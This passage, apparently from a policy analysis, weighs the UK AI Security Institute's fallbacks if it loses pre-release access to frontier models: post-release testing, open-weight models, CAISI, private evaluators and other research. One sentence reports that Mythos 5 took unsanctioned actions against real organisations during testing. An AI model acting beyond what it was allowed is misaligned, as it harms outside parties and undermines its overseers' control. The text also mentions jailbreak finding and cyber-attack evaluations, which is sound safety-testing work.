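| Testing after release | What the public can get from a model | The time before launch, versions without safeguards, models on restricted release |
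| Testing open-weight models | What those models can do without safeguards, and how they work inside | Abilities that only closed models have so far |
| Relying on CAISI | What American government testers found | Its own choice of questions, and any results Washington keeps back |
| Relying on private evaluators | Detailed findings on particular dangers | Classified knowledge, and findings the developer won't release |
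| Shifting to other research | How to test and control models better | What the newest models can do |

*Testing after release* would disadvantage AISI least when a developer puts a model on general sale soon after finishing it. AISI could begin on launch day and would still find jailbreaks, which the developer would presumably want to fix. But it would be testing as an ordinary customer, subject to the account bans and refusals that special access removes.

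This fallback fails for a model with no public version, such as Mythos Preview, and under an order like the one in June.

Open-weight models give testers more freedom than OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have given the AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers can retrain the models and study their inner workings, and safeguards hardly hinder them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers tried again a few times. Open-weight models also cost less to test. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

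But these open models trail the best closed ones, by about three months on Raschka's general measure and four to seven on AISI's cyber tests. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and got as far on a simulated corporate network as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

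Kimi K3 closed part of the gap within weeks. It got about six steps further into that network than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 32% on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It was the first open-weight model known to complete the whole network attack. Mythos Preview had done so in April, so an institute that relied on open models would have seen this ability about three months late. The institute would not have seen the most serious kind of browser attack, because Kimi K3 never achieved one.

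Some dangers are also specific to one model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real organisations during AISI's tests, and an institute could not have predicted this by testing Kimi. Testing a Chinese model also cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open models. China could also stop its companies from releasing their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough computing power to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which is a lot for a university department but a small part of a national supercomputer.

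*Relying on CAISI* would be the easiest option for a British minister to explain, since the two institutes already work together. But CAISI is part of the same government that might have cut AISI off. Washington might well share CAISI's results afterwards if it only wanted to test first, but it would probably withhold them if it wanted to keep a dangerous ability secret, which is when AISI would need them most.

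CAISI would also decide what to test, and it has no particular reason to check whether a safeguard works in Korean or whether a model could attack the control systems of a British power station.

*Private evaluators* can do excellent work, as SecureBio's 18-day examination of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. AISI could read their published reports or pay them to study a particular danger. But like AISI, they depend on the developer's permission, and they may also need its approval to publish their findings. They usually lack the classified knowledge of weapons that a government tester can draw on. An export control like the one in June would also cover British evaluators such as Apollo Research, leaving AISI to rely on American ones.

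These fallbacks would give AISI a decent picture of what publicly available models can do, a few weeks or months late. They would not replace tests of an unreleased model without its safeguards, and they would reveal very little about a model that the developer supplies only to American organisations. The fifth premise therefore holds, although losing access to an ordinary new chatbot would hurt AISI's work much less than losing access to a model like Mythos.

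*Shifting to other research* would give AISI's staff useful work but would not replace the lost knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers. The industry adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

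Much of this is worth doing anyway, and some of it needs no permission from a developer. But AISI's testers maintain their skills partly by working on the newest models. After a year without those models, AISI would have less expertise to offer developers in return for access.
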